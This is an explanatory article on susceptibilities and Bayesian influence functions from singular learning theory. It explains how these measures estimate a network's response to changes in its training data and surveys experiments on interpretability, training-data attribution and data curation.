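# Susceptibilities and Bayesian influence functions as tools for choosing training data

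## What are susceptibilities and Bayesian influence functions, and what is data curation?

Susceptibilities and Bayesian influence functions estimate how a trained neural network would change if its training data were weighted differently. Both come from singular learning theory (SLT), which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed to describe statistical learning in models such as neural networks. Researchers at the AI safety organisation Timaeus and their collaborators turned parts of SLT into practical measurements, at first to explain how networks work internally and later to choose their training data.

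A susceptibility measures how fast a chosen property of a network changes as the training data shifts toward a particular kind of text or a particular example. The property is averaged over many slight variations of the network's weights. A Bayesian influence function (BIF) estimates how much a chosen quantity, usually the network's error on another example, would change if a single training example counted for more.

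### What a low loss leaves open

A neural network is a very long formula with adjustable numbers called weights. Training starts from more or less random weights. The developer feeds in a batch of examples and computes a loss, a number that measures how badly the network predicts them. For a language model, the loss on a word is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that word, so a confident correct prediction has a loss near zero and a confident wrong one has a high loss. An algorithm called gradient descent then adjusts each weight slightly to lower the loss and moves on to the next batch. The trained weights determine how the network arrives at its answers, and nobody writes that procedure by hand.

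Networks can reach the same loss by different procedures. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers (the design behind today's language models) to classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid. They built a million training strings on which two rules always agree. One rule, Equal-Count, accepts any string with as many opening as closing brackets. The other, Nested, also requires every closing bracket to match an earlier opening one. Every network reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the same kind. The researchers then tested the networks on 1,000 strings that satisfy Equal-Count but not Nested, such as "))((". One cluster of networks accepted almost all of these strings, another rejected most of them, and a few networks judged a string by its first bracket alone. Among networks with two or three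 layers, the random seed could affect which rule a network learned.

Brackets are a toy problem, built so that the two rules are easy to tell apart. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) expect large networks to contain something messier, closer to a collection of partial programs and rules of thumb. They still treat the ambiguity as central to alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to try to do what a human wants. If a well-behaved network and a badly behaved one give the same answers on every test that a developer thinks to run, more tests of the same kind will not distinguish them. They point out that most alignment methods in use work by changing a model's effective training data, as when developers fine-tune it on demonstrations of good behaviour or train it on human judgements of which answer is better. It therefore matters which data leads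 to which internal procedure, and developers cannot learn that from the loss alone.

### The posterior and the learning coefficient

SLT addresses the difference by examining the weight settings around a solution as well as the solution itself. It belongs to Bayesian statistics, which centres on the posterior, a probability distribution over all possible weight settings that favours those fitting the training data well. To form the posterior, we start with an initial distribution over the weights, then multiply the probability of each setting by a factor that shrinks exponentially as the total loss there grows. A region of weights can have a large share of the posterior because its best point has a very low loss, or because it contains a great many settings almost as good as its best one.

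The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures that roominess. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define it by volume. Take a point where the loss is at a local minimum, allow a small tolerance ε above that minimum, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss stays within the tolerance. As ε shrinks, so does the volume, and in the simplest case it follows the law

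V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

where the exponent λ is the LLC. A low λ means that the volume shrinks slowly, so there are many ways to vary the weights without raising the loss by much.

In one of their examples, the bowl w₁² + w₂², λ is 1 around the bottom, and halving the tolerance halves the available area. In another, the surface w₁²w₂⁴, λ is 1/4, and halving the tolerance leaves about 84% of the area. This surface has long flat valleys because the loss is zero whenever either weight is zero.

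Textbook statistics mostly deals with regular models, in which any change to the parameters changes the model's predictions. At every minimum of such a model, the loss curves upward in all directions and λ equals half the number of parameters, so λ can't distinguish one solution from another. Neural networks are singular, meaning that many weight settings compute the same function. In *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland (2025) gives the example of a "dead" neuron, whose output is zero for every input. Its outgoing weights can take any value without affecting the network's predictions.

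The mathematician Daniel Murfet offered a way to picture the consequence in an interview with Filan, in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*. Imagine a model with ten weights. If the loss near one minimum looks like a sum of ten squares, the LLC there is 5, the regular value. If only eight squares appear near another minimum, two weights are free to wander and the LLC is 4. In such cases the LLC is half the number of directions that the solution really pins down, and for that reason researchers read it as a measure of complexity. (In general it need not be a half-integer, as the value of 1/4 above shows.)

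There is evidence that the LLC reflects differences between models that the training loss does not. When Lau and colleagues trained an image classifier with higher learning rates, smaller batches or more momentum, the estimated LLC fell and accuracy on test images rose, although most runs ended with a training loss near zero. A recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), also presents the LLC as a way to distinguish models with similar training losses.

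Watanabe's theory scores a solution by both its loss and its complexity. With n training examples, a solution with loss L and LLC λ has a score of approximately n × L + λ × log n, and the posterior gives more probability to the region with the lower score. If two solutions have equal loss, the simpler one is therefore more probable. If the simpler one has a higher loss, the result depends on the amount of data. Suppose a crude solution has a loss 0.01 higher per example than an accurate one, but an LLC that is lower by 20. The crude solution then has the lower score up to roughly 20,000 examples, and the accurate one has the lower score after that. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues see this as a warning for alignment, because training could settle on a simplified version of the intended behaviour even when unlimited data would single out the right one.

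### Staying near one trained network

Developers train a network by gradient descent, usually only once, rather than drawing it from a posterior. SLT's predictions therefore apply to trained networks only to the extent that gradient descent tends to find the solutions the posterior favours. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) cites some theoretical and experimental support for that link but calls it a hypothesis. Any forecast about retraining made with these tools depends on the same assumption. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) also distinguishes susceptibilities, which describe an average over a posterior, from its own experiments, which record what a network does when its training actually continues.

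The full posterior of a large network is also far too big to compute, so researchers instead use a local posterior, which puts almost all of the probability near one trained network's weights. They get it by adding a penalty that grows with the squared distance from those weights.

To explore this neighbourhood, they use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). As in ordinary training, each step computes the gradient on a small batch of data and moves the weights downhill, but SGLD also pulls the weights back toward the starting network and adds random noise. The noise keeps the weights from settling at the bottom, so they keep moving and spend more of their time in wide regions of low loss. The positions they pass through serve as an approximate sample from the local posterior. To estimate the LLC, for instance, a researcher averages how far the loss at these positions rises above its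 starting value and multiplies by a known factor, so a very small rise indicates a simple solution.

An observable is any function of the weights, and researchers can average it over the same walk. It might be the loss on a benchmark, or the loss when only one attention head (a component that carries information from earlier words to later ones) varies. Both a susceptibility and a BIF come from the covariance between an observable and the loss on a given piece of data, which measures how much the two rise and fall together during the walk. Much of their appeal is that they don't require retraining.

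The two tools are closely related. Hoogland calls the BIF a "data susceptibility", and in practice the two differ mainly in the choice of observable. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced susceptibilities in *Structural Inference*, where they tracked individual attention heads to learn what the parts of a network do. In *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025) tracked the loss on single examples to learn which data influenced a given prediction.

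### Attribution and curation

The second aim is called training data attribution, which means estimating which training examples are responsible for a model's behaviour. In principle, a developer could measure an example's effect by removing it, training again from scratch and comparing the two models. This is infeasible with millions of examples and a model that is expensive to train, so researchers look for estimates they can compute from the finished network.

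Data curation means choosing, filtering or reweighting training data. Developers already do a great deal of it, using human labour and other models. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) describes one effort that began with 40 million pairs of answers and kept 26 million for training reward models, which learn from human preferences to score the answers of other AI systems. Reweighting is a milder form of curation in which the developer keeps every example but gives some more weight than others.

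Attribution traces a model's behaviour back to its training data, while curation changes the data in the hope of producing a behaviour. A good enough attribution method should therefore help a curator see which examples to favour before starting a training run. Wang and Murfet make this connection explicit with a method they call patterning, which solves the susceptibility calculation backwards, from a desired change to the data weights that should produce it.

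### From Timaeus to Resolution

Most of this work comes from one small group, Timaeus, which started in October 2023 with four people and $145,000. By early 2025 it had eight staff and about $2.5 million for the year, and it divided its programme into "reading" models (interpretability) and "writing" them (alignment).

In June 2026 researchers from Timaeus and the alignment team of the UK government's AI Security Institute formed a nonprofit called Sequent, whose launch Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461*. Its founders included Geoffrey Irving, until then the institute's chief scientist, and Murfet and Jesse Hoogland from Timaeus. Two weeks later it changed its name to Resolution because a young software-verification company was already called Sequent. Irving explains in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform* that the new name alludes in part to the resolution of singularities, a technique for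 rewriting singular shapes in a form that is easier to analyse. Watanabe's theory depends on this technique.

Resolution wants stronger grounds for confidence that a superintelligent system would be safe before anyone trains one, and it plans to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. It publishes openly by default, subject to a review for dual-use risks. It has much more funding than Timaeus. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes $108 million in base funding and a further $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) extends the measurements beyond language to networks trained on data from physics.

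### Three uses for the same measurement

All of these organisations present the work as safety research, but a tool that can identify which data produces which behaviour could also identify which data makes a model more capable. Hoogland said in 2025 that "alignment techniques are capability techniques", meaning that developers use the same training methods for both and change only the data. The definition of an observable isn't restricted to safety, so a researcher can use a measure of bias or the loss on a set of mathematics problems in the same calculation. Only experiments can show whether it would work equally well for both, and no published test has yet shown a broad gain in capability.

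A researcher who uses the measurement to explain a model does not change the model. Baker and colleagues, for example, used it to distinguish the attention heads that continue repeated sequences from those with other functions in a language model with 3 million parameters. Such findings may eventually help people build better models, but only after further steps beyond the measurement itself.

Correcting a fault means retraining the model towards a narrow target that the developer has chosen in advance. Wang and colleagues worked on a reward model that tended to favour long and heavily formatted answers, whether or not they were correct. A successful correction raises the score on a test designed to expose the fault, but it may not add to the model's knowledge. The higher score is therefore weak evidence of greater general ability.

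Raising general ability would mean finding data weights that improve a model across many unrelated tasks. Existing data curation methods already aim at something similar, since they typically target overall loss or benchmark accuracy, as Wang and Murfet note. To show that susceptibilities or BIFs add anything, a researcher would need to get gains on a wide range of tests and beat existing methods with similar resources. If a technique built for safety did this, it would be an example of capability spillover, a gain in general model ability that comes from safety research.

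## How does a susceptibility measure a model's response to a change in its data?

To compute a susceptibility, a researcher has to choose an observable and a change to the data. The change is usually a mixture. Suppose q is the distribution of a model's training data and q′ is the distribution of something the researcher might add, such as legal opinions or copies of a single document. For a number h between 0 and 1, the mixture is

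q_h = (1 − h)q + hq′

At h = 0 this is the original data. At h = 0.01, about one example in a hundred comes from q′.

Each value of h has its own posterior, so the average of the observable φ over that posterior, written ⟨φ⟩_h, depends on h too. Baker and colleagues define the susceptibility χ as the rate at which this average changes as h moves away from zero, divided by a constant:

χ = (1/nβ) × d⟨φ⟩_h/dh, at h = 0

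Here n is the number of training examples and β is a setting called the inverse temperature. Their product controls how strongly the posterior concentrates on weights with low loss.

The definition compares the posterior for the original data with the posterior for slightly different data. A short calculation avoids the need to sample a new posterior for every document that a developer might add, which would be too slow.

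### From a derivative to a covariance

Take one setting of the weights, w, with average loss L(w) on the original data and L′(w) on the new data. Its loss on the mixture is (1 − h)L(w) + hL′(w). As h rises, that loss changes at the rate

ΔL(w) = L′(w) − L(w)

which is negative for weights that predict the new data better than the old.

The posterior probability of w is proportional to its initial probability times exp(−nβ × loss). A small increase in h therefore multiplies the probability of w by exp(−nβhΔL(w)), or roughly 1 − nβhΔL(w). Weights with a negative ΔL gain probability and the others lose it.

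This affects the average of φ in two ways. The sum of φ over all weights, each counted according to its probability, changes at the rate −nβ⟨φΔL⟩, where the angle brackets again mean a posterior average. The probabilities no longer add up to one, however, because their total has changed at the rate −nβ⟨ΔL⟩. Dividing by the new total corrects for this and contributes +nβ⟨φ⟩⟨ΔL⟩. Together these give

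d⟨φ⟩_h/dh = −nβ(⟨φΔL⟩ − ⟨φ⟩⟨ΔL⟩)

The expression in brackets is the covariance of φ and ΔL. Dividing by nβ leaves

χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL)

The method needs no retraining because every average on the right-hand side is taken over the posterior for the original data. A researcher runs SGLD around the existing network and records both the observable and the loss on the new data at each sampled position. To test another document, the researcher only has to compute its loss at the same positions.

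Physicists call this result the fluctuation–dissipation theorem. It says that a system's natural fluctuations determine how it responds to a small push. Elliott and Murfet (2026), in *Susceptibilities and Patterning*, illustrate it with a simplified magnet, a 20 × 20 grid of spins that point up or down and tend to align with their neighbours. They divided the grid into three regions, with a wall between two of them, and measured the covariance between single spins and the total of each region. It was between 25 and 41 for a spin and its own region, but only 0 to 1 for a spin and the region across the wall. The fluctuations alone were enough to recover the grid's layout. In a neural network, the weights take the place of the spins, and a change in the data replaces the magnetic field.

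### A worked example

Suppose SGLD produces four equally likely samples of the weights, and the observable is the loss on a set of algebra problems. The last two columns give the loss on a document minus the average loss on the training data.

| Sample | Algebra loss | Document A | Document B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 1.0 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

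The average algebra loss is 1.1, so the four samples' losses differ from it by −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3. The values for each document already average zero, so to get the covariance with document A, we multiply each difference by the value in A's column, which gives 0.09, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.09, and take the average, 0.05. The susceptibility is the negative of the covariance, −0.05. Samples that are good at predicting A are also good at algebra, so training on more of A should lower the algebra loss.

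For document B the products are −0.03, 0.01, −0.01 and 0.03. They cancel, and the susceptibility is zero.

To forecast a change in loss, we multiply the susceptibility by nβ again and by the fraction of the data shifted. With nβ = 30, the value Baker and colleagues used in their experiments, shifting 1% of the data to document A should change the algebra loss by 30 × (−0.05) × 0.01 = −0.015, from 1.1 to 1.085. Recalculating the probabilities of the four samples exactly also gives 1.085.

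A susceptibility is the slope at the starting point, so a developer can rely on it only for modest changes to the data. If document A replaced all of the training data, the same straight line would predict an algebra loss of −0.4, although a language model's loss can't be negative. The exact calculation gives about 0.80, because nearly all of the probability moves to the first sample.

The zero for document B means only that adding more of B would leave the average algebra loss at 1.1. The addition would still favour the two middle samples and make extreme algebra losses less likely.

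### Building the susceptibility matrix

Language models predict text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Researchers can treat each token, together with the text before it, as a separate addition to the data. If ℓ(w) is the loss on that token, its per-token susceptibility is

χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L)

A dataset's susceptibility is the average of its per-token susceptibilities, so researchers who have the per-token values can calculate the model's response to any mixture of those tokens.

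Baker and colleagues checked this by comparing per-token averages with susceptibilities estimated separately for whole datasets. The correlation was 0.958. Their mixtures contained 10% new data, so the theory predicted a slope of 10, and the fitted slope was 9.794.

A susceptibility matrix puts these numbers in a table, with one row per observable and one column per example. Suppose the four samples above also have losses of 1.2, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.2 on a set of French sentences. The matrix is then

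| Observable | Document A | Document B |
|---|---|---|
| Algebra loss | −0.05 | 0 |
| French loss | 0 | −0.01 |

An equal mixture of the two documents has a susceptibility of −0.025 for algebra and −0.005 for French. Each row shows which data would help or harm one skill, and each column shows all the skills that one document would affect.

### What the observable decides

The purpose of the calculation depends on φ. If φ is the loss on a benchmark, the susceptibility estimates which data would improve or worsen the model's performance on it. If φ is the loss on one other example, the susceptibility is a Bayesian influence function (BIF), apart from scaling.

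Baker and colleagues instead built observables confined to one component. To study an attention head, they let only the head's weights vary and hold all the others at their trained values. The observable is how far the model's overall loss rises above its starting value. Its posterior average is proportional to a version of the LLC for that head alone, so the susceptibility describes how the head's complexity would respond to a change in the data, but not whether the model would become better at anything.

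The sign is still informative once the researchers have subtracted each head's average. A negative value means that changes to the head that damage the model overall also tend to make the token less likely. We would expect this if the head helps to predict the token, and Baker and colleagues call it expression. A positive value, which they call suppression, means that the damaging changes tend to make the token more likely. This suggests that the head normally makes the token less likely.

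The sampling method leaves an unknown scaling factor in each head's row, as Elliott and Murfet explain. Researchers remove it by dividing the row by its standard deviation, which lets them compare the pattern of responses in two heads, but not the overall strength.

Elliott and Murfet's analysis also implies that benchmark and component observables depend on different features of the loss landscape. They calculate the covariance for a regular model with a lot of data. Each direction in weight space contributes the slope of the observable times the slope of the document's loss, divided by the curvature of the training loss in that direction. Flat directions count most because the weights vary most along them. A document can therefore have a large susceptibility if the network can change its predictions on that document without much worsening its overall performance.

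The loss on a benchmark usually has some slope at the trained weights, because training minimised the loss on other data. A component's loss is at its minimum there, so it has no slope and its leading contribution vanishes. The susceptibility then depends on finer details, such as how the curvature changes. Real networks are singular, so these formulas don't apply to them directly, but the covariance is still well defined.

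### Finding a known circuit

*Structural Inference* (Baker et al., ICLR 2026) studied a transformer with 3 million parameters and two layers of eight attention heads each. The model had learned to predict text from the Pile, a large public collection that includes web pages, computer code, patents, emails and court opinions. The researchers took 20,000 tokens from each of more than a dozen datasets and computed a susceptibility for every pair of token and head.

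They then applied principal component analysis, a standard way to summarise a large table by its strongest patterns. Each principal component gives every token a score and every head a loading, and heads with loadings of the same sign respond similarly to the tokens. They analysed the two layers separately.

The first component, which was nearly the same for all heads, accounted for 95.34% of the variation in the first layer and 99.14% in the second. Susceptibilities were broadly negative for spaces and the starts of words, and positive for word endings, closing brackets and repeated sequences. Baker and colleagues connect this pattern with dividing text into words, one of the first things a language model has to learn.

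The second component separated the heads by function. An induction head continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. If "Prior Art" has occurred once and "Prior" appears again, the head raises the probability of "Art". It relies on first-layer heads that pass along information about the current and previous tokens. Earlier research had identified five heads in this network as parts of this induction circuit. All five had positive loadings on the second component, and the other eleven had negative ones. The signs indicate that the circuit expresses repeated sequences while the other heads tend to suppress them.

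This component accounted for only 1.83% of the variation in the first layer and 0.39% in the second, so it could easily have been an accident of one model or sample. Baker and colleagues trained three more networks from different random seeds and found the induction circuit in the second component each time. The loadings also changed little when they drew new samples of tokens. In a separate analysis, they tracked whole-dataset susceptibilities during training and could again distinguish the induction heads from most other heads in their layer.

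The third component was less clear. It included three heads that earlier experiments had linked to bracket matching, but also others with no obvious connection to it.

Researchers more often study a head by ablation, which means switching it off and measuring how the loss changes. In the cases that Baker and colleagues compared, ablation results and susceptibilities had negligible correlation. The two methods evidently measure different things, although a low correlation doesn't show that either is right. The match with the induction circuit is better evidence for susceptibilities. Researchers already knew about that circuit, so the experiment was more a test of the method than a discovery.

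A head's responses to individual tokens helped explain its response to an entire dataset. One first-layer head had an unusually negative susceptibility to computer code, and about a third of the difference between it and another head came from its stronger response to spaces, which are common in code. A token's susceptibility also depended on context. For another head, the token "to" had a positive susceptibility in ordinary sentences but a negative one inside typesetting commands for mathematics.

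### Clusters in Pythia-14M

Pythia is a family of open language models of different sizes, all trained on the Pile. In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) studied the 14-million-parameter model to see whether susceptibilities could reveal structure that nobody had specified in advance. They sampled 60,000 tokens in context from each of 13 parts of the Pile, 780,000 in all. They used each token's column of the matrix, which has one number per attention head, as that token's response profile.

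The researchers linked every token to the 45 others with the most similar profiles, then searched for clusters with many links inside and few leading out. They found 510. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, labeled each cluster, and the researchers reviewed the labels by hand. They also examined 30 randomly chosen clusters, and in most of them a single theme described more than 90% of the tokens.

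The clusters often reflected a token's role rather than its identity. Asterisks were in one group of clusters when they meant multiplication and in a different cluster when they marked emphasis in formatted text. The letters h, u, y, o and w shared a cluster when they were variables after a multiplication sign, and another cluster contained "will", "must", "should" and "would" after the subject of a sentence.

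In their mathematical explanation, Gordon and colleagues describe the data as a combination of patterns that make certain tokens likely to follow certain contexts. A token's response profile is then a sum over these patterns, where each term multiplies how strongly the pattern accounts for the token by how strongly the model responds to the pattern. Tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons should therefore have similar profiles, if the model has learned the relevant patterns. Computing the patterns exactly would require the full probability distribution of the text, which nobody has, so the link between any particular cluster and a pattern is still a hypothesis.

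As an independent check, the researchers compared their clusters with the output of sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to break a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. A cluster matched if some feature was unusually active on its tokens but not on tokens from a random selection of other clusters. Of the 510 clusters, 259 (50.8%) matched.

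The overlap is substantial for two very different methods, but the figure is hard to interpret on its own. The features came from Pythia-70M, a larger model, because none were available for Pythia-14M. Several features can also be active on the same token, but the clustering put each token in at most one group. Gordon and colleagues caution that the comparison does not establish a one-to-one correspondence.

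They also tested whether the clusters were specific to one small model. In Pythia models with 31 million to 1.4 billion parameters, tokens from the same cluster still had more similar profiles than random groups of tokens did. But when they repeated the search for clusters in the larger models, they found only 241 to 358. This may be because sampling is harder in larger models, or because these models respond to more patterns at once, which could make the clusters less distinct.

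Someone choosing training data might be able to use the clusters to sort text by its effect on a model instead of by source or topic. Gordon and colleagues did not try to change the model using the clusters, and left that to later work.

### Networks trained on physical data

The experiments in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* always use the loss on a dataset as the observable. They study how well a network is learning a task, using two simulated systems in which the data can be varied precisely.

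In one of them, 64 particles fall and collide in a box, and a small transformer predicts their positions and speeds a moment later. The researchers had no second dataset to mix in. Instead, they picked a measurable property ψ, the total force of all the collisions at a given moment, and gave each state x of the system a weight proportional to exp(hψ(x)). Raising h shifts the data towards states with more violent collisions. The susceptibility now contains one covariance inside another:

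χ = −Cov_w(φ, Cov_x(ψ, ℓ))

The inner covariance is taken over the data and measures whether the network's loss is higher on states with stronger collisions. The outer covariance is taken over samples of the weights, as before. Since ψ can be almost any measurable property, this version may be useful when it is hard to assemble a separate dataset with the desired property.

The researchers computed the susceptibility twice, once with all the weights free to vary and once with only the attention heads free, since information passes between particles through the heads. The restricted susceptibility was positive early in training, so extra collisions would have raised the loss. It turned negative just as the network's error on colliding particles fell rapidly. The unrestricted susceptibility stayed flat, even though both used the prediction error on the same data. In this case the researchers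 could also measure the network's skill at predicting collisions directly, from its error on colliding particles.

In the other experiment, the researchers went further by using a susceptibility to choose data and then retraining the network. They generated 16 × 16 grids in which each site is occupied with probability p, and kept only those that percolate, meaning a connected path of occupied sites runs from the bottom to the top. They trained a transformer with 15 million parameters on grids with p between 0.35 and 0.6 to predict the sites one at a time. They wanted to know which values of p were best for learning percolation.

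For each p, the observable was the loss on grids generated with that p, and the change in the data was a small increase in p. The susceptibility was negative for p below about 0.475, the middle of the training range, and positive above it. It moved towards zero during training. This showed only that the network fitted the middle of the range best at first and later fitted all of it. Most sites in a grid don't affect whether a path exists, and their losses dominated the result.

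The researchers therefore kept only the part of the calculation from critical sites, which must be occupied for a path to exist, given the sites the network has already seen. This part was positive for every p and largest when p was small. They concluded that grids with a lower p would make percolation easier to learn.

To test the prediction, they trained new networks on data that favoured either low or high values of p. They gave each network the bottom half of 16,384 grids, had it fill in the rest, and measured the height of the tallest connected cluster. Networks trained mostly on low values learned to produce percolating grids faster, and those trained mostly on high values learned to do so more slowly.

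This is direct evidence that a susceptibility can guide the choice of data towards better performance, though for one narrow skill in an artificial setting. The result also depended on human knowledge of the task, because the ordinary susceptibility did not point to low values of p, and the researchers got a useful answer only after working out which sites mattered.

They compared their measurement with three simpler ones. The loss at each p did not rise or fall steadily with p, and the size of its gradient was too noisy to rank the values of p. The third measurement, how closely the gradient at each p agreed with the gradient for critical sites, recovered part of the same signal without posterior sampling. It ranked the values of p consistently throughout training, but it changed sign twice while the network was learning percolation and separated the values less clearly than their measurement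 did.

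## How does a Bayesian influence function score training examples, and how accurate is it?

The Bayesian influence function (BIF) builds on the classical influence function, which statisticians introduced in the 1970s to find the data points that most affect a fitted model. Both estimate the effect of giving one training example slightly more weight.

### The classical formula

Suppose that training minimises the total m₁ℓ₁(w) + m₂ℓ₂(w) + … + mₙℓₙ(w), where ℓᵢ(w) is the loss on example i and each multiplier mᵢ normally equals 1. If we raise one multiplier a little, the minimum moves from the trained weights w* to a point nearby, and the observable φ changes with it. The classical influence is the rate of that change:

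IF(i, φ) = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ

The gradient ∇ℓᵢ gives how steeply the loss on example i changes with each weight, and ∇φ does the same for the observable. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss, and it measures how sharply that loss curves in each direction.

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. Extra emphasis on example i pushes the weights in the direction that lowers the loss on that example. The loss on the rest of the data limits how far they move, most strongly in directions where the training loss curves sharply. Multiplying by H⁻¹ divides the push by the curvature, which gives the distance the weights move, and ∇φ converts that movement into a change in the observable.

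In a model with two weights, the training loss might have a curvature of 100 in one direction and 1 in the other. If the gradients of φ and of the example's loss both have a component of 1 in each direction, the influence is −(1/100 + 1/1) = −1.01. Almost all of it comes from the direction with lower curvature. If φ is a loss, the minus sign means that giving this example more weight in training would lower φ.

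If the smaller curvature fell to 0.01, that direction would contribute 100 instead of 1, and at zero the formula would divide by zero. Singular models such as neural networks have many flat directions. No single setting is best along a flat direction, so there is no unique new minimum at which to measure φ. Researchers usually address this by damping, which means adding a small constant γ to every curvature before inverting the matrix.

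The Hessian of a large network is also too big to store. For a network with 3 billion weights, it has about 9 × 10¹⁸ entries. The leading workaround is EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which ignores interactions between layers and approximates each layer's block of the Hessian by combining two much smaller matrices. EK-FAC handles only linear and convolutional layers, and its simplifications introduce errors that remain even with more data.

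### From one minimum to a distribution

Kreer and colleagues avoid the Hessian by tracking the posterior average of φ instead of its value at a single minimum. The calculation that turned a susceptibility into a covariance also works here, and it gives

BIF(i, φ) = −Cov(ℓᵢ, φ)

The covariance exists even where the loss is flat. For a single trained network, the local BIF takes the covariance over the local posterior, in which the probability of weights w is proportional to exp(−Σℓₖ(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²). The constant γ sets the strength of the penalty on distance from the trained weights w*.

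In a regular model with plenty of data, the BIF reduces to the classical formula. The variance of the weights in each direction is then one divided by the curvature. To a first approximation, each direction therefore contributes the product of the two slopes divided by the curvature, as in Elliott and Murfet's calculation. These contributions add up to ∇φᵀH⁻¹∇ℓᵢ, which again gives −1.01 in the two-weight example.

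The next term in the expansion is −½ tr(H_φ H⁻¹ Hᵢ H⁻¹), where H_φ and Hᵢ are the Hessians of the observable and of example i's loss, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Because H grows in proportion to the number of training examples n, the classical term shrinks like 1/n and this correction like 1/n², so the classical term dominates in large datasets. The local BIF replaces H with H + γI, where I is the identity matrix, and this gives exactly the damped version of the classical formula.

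The local BIF still depends on γ, which the researcher chooses. In a perfectly flat direction, the local posterior has a variance of 1/γ, so this choice determines how much that direction counts. Kreer and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous way to choose γ or the temperature, although both are part of the local BIF's definition. The derivation also assumes a bowl-shaped minimum, which neural networks lack. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether a BIF predicts the result of retraining a network.

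### The estimate step by step

To estimate BIFs, a researcher needs training examples to score and queries, which are the examples whose losses serve as observables.

1. Start several independent SGLD walks, called chains, at the trained weights.
2. At each position, run the network on every training example and every query, and record the losses. Each recorded position is a draw.
3. Take one SGLD step, using the gradient from a separate random batch of training data, and return to step 2.
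4. Arrange the losses in a table with one row per example and one column per draw. The BIF of training example i on query j is minus the sample covariance of their two rows.

With N draws in total, the last step computes

−(1/(N − 1)) × Σₜ (ℓᵢ(wₜ) − ℓ̄ᵢ)(ℓⱼ(wₜ) − ℓ̄ⱼ)

where the bars denote averages over the draws. Kreer and colleagues used four chains of 100 draws for their main retraining test. In some runs they discarded the first draws of each chain, and in most of their language experiments they let only the attention weights vary.

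A language model's loss on a passage is the sum of its losses on the tokens. If the researcher stores the token losses separately, the same run gives the influence of every training token on every query token. Researchers also commonly divide each covariance by the standard deviations of the two losses, which turns it into a correlation between −1 and 1. Otherwise a few examples with very unstable losses can dominate the results.

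### The same covariance as a susceptibility

The per-token susceptibility from the previous section is −Cov(φ, ℓᵢ − L), where L is the average training loss. Expanding it gives

χᵢ = BIF(i, φ) + Cov(φ, L)

The last term is the same for every example, so susceptibilities and BIFs rank the training data identically for a fixed observable and posterior. They become equal once the researcher subtracts the average over examples, as Baker and colleagues do when they standardise their matrix. The only other difference is the observable researchers usually choose.

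The constant can change the sign, though. Suppose the query's loss has a covariance of 0.02 with the average training loss, and covariances of 0.05 and 0.01 with the losses on examples A and B. The BIFs are −0.05 and −0.01, so extra weight on either example should lower the query's loss. The susceptibilities are −0.03 and +0.01. A susceptibility describes a mixture in which the new example displaces some of the existing data, and B's is positive because B is less useful than the data it displaces. The susceptibility is therefore the more relevant score for a developer with a fixed training budget.

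### Retraining image classifiers

Kreer and colleagues first inspected examples by eye. In the language model Pythia-2.8B, tokens with strongly correlated losses often had related meanings, such as "She" and the French "elle", or "3" and "three". In Inception-v1, an image classifier, the BIF and EK-FAC often gave their highest scores to similar or identical training images. Sometimes their scores had opposite signs. For a picture of a lemon, the BIF scored images of oranges as helpful and EK-FAC scored them as harmful. Kreer and colleagues suggest that both could be right at different levels of detail, since oranges may help a model recognise fruit in general but make it harder to tell fruits apart.

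They also retrained models to test whether the scores predict anything, since plausible examples don't show that. The test used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and a ResNet-9 image classifier with about 2 million parameters. They computed scores from one trained model, then trained 100 new ones from scratch on random subsets of the scored images. They predicted a retrained model's loss by adding up the influence scores of the images in its subset. The linear datamodelling score (LDS) is the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses, where 1 means a perfect ordering and 0 means no relationship.

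They compared four methods on 10,000 test images: the BIF, EK-FAC, GradSim and TRAK. GradSim drops the Hessian and multiplies the two gradients together. TRAK compresses the gradients by random projection and uses a correction for curvature that takes less computation. The BIF and EK-FAC both beat the other two throughout. The BIF did slightly better than EK-FAC when the set of scored images was small and slightly worse when it was large, though the difference for large sets was within the margin of error. TRAK's result is less informative because it normally averages over several trained models but had only one here.

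The BIF's advantage on small datasets might come from the higher-order terms that the classical formula leaves out, but Kreer and colleagues could not rule out other explanations, such as errors in EK-FAC's approximation of the Hessian.

The researchers ran the whole experiment five times with different random seeds. The scores varied substantially between runs, but the BIF and EK-FAC scores rose and fell together. They concluded that either the LDS is an unreliable measure or influence functions in general fail to capture the true effect of individual examples.

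Later work supports at least the first explanation. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) measured how much a retrained model's output depends on chance, such as the order of the data, and how much it depends on the choice of training subset. For a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, the variance due to chance was 3.43 times the variance due to the subset. In their two language tasks, the ratios were 0.19 and 0.39.

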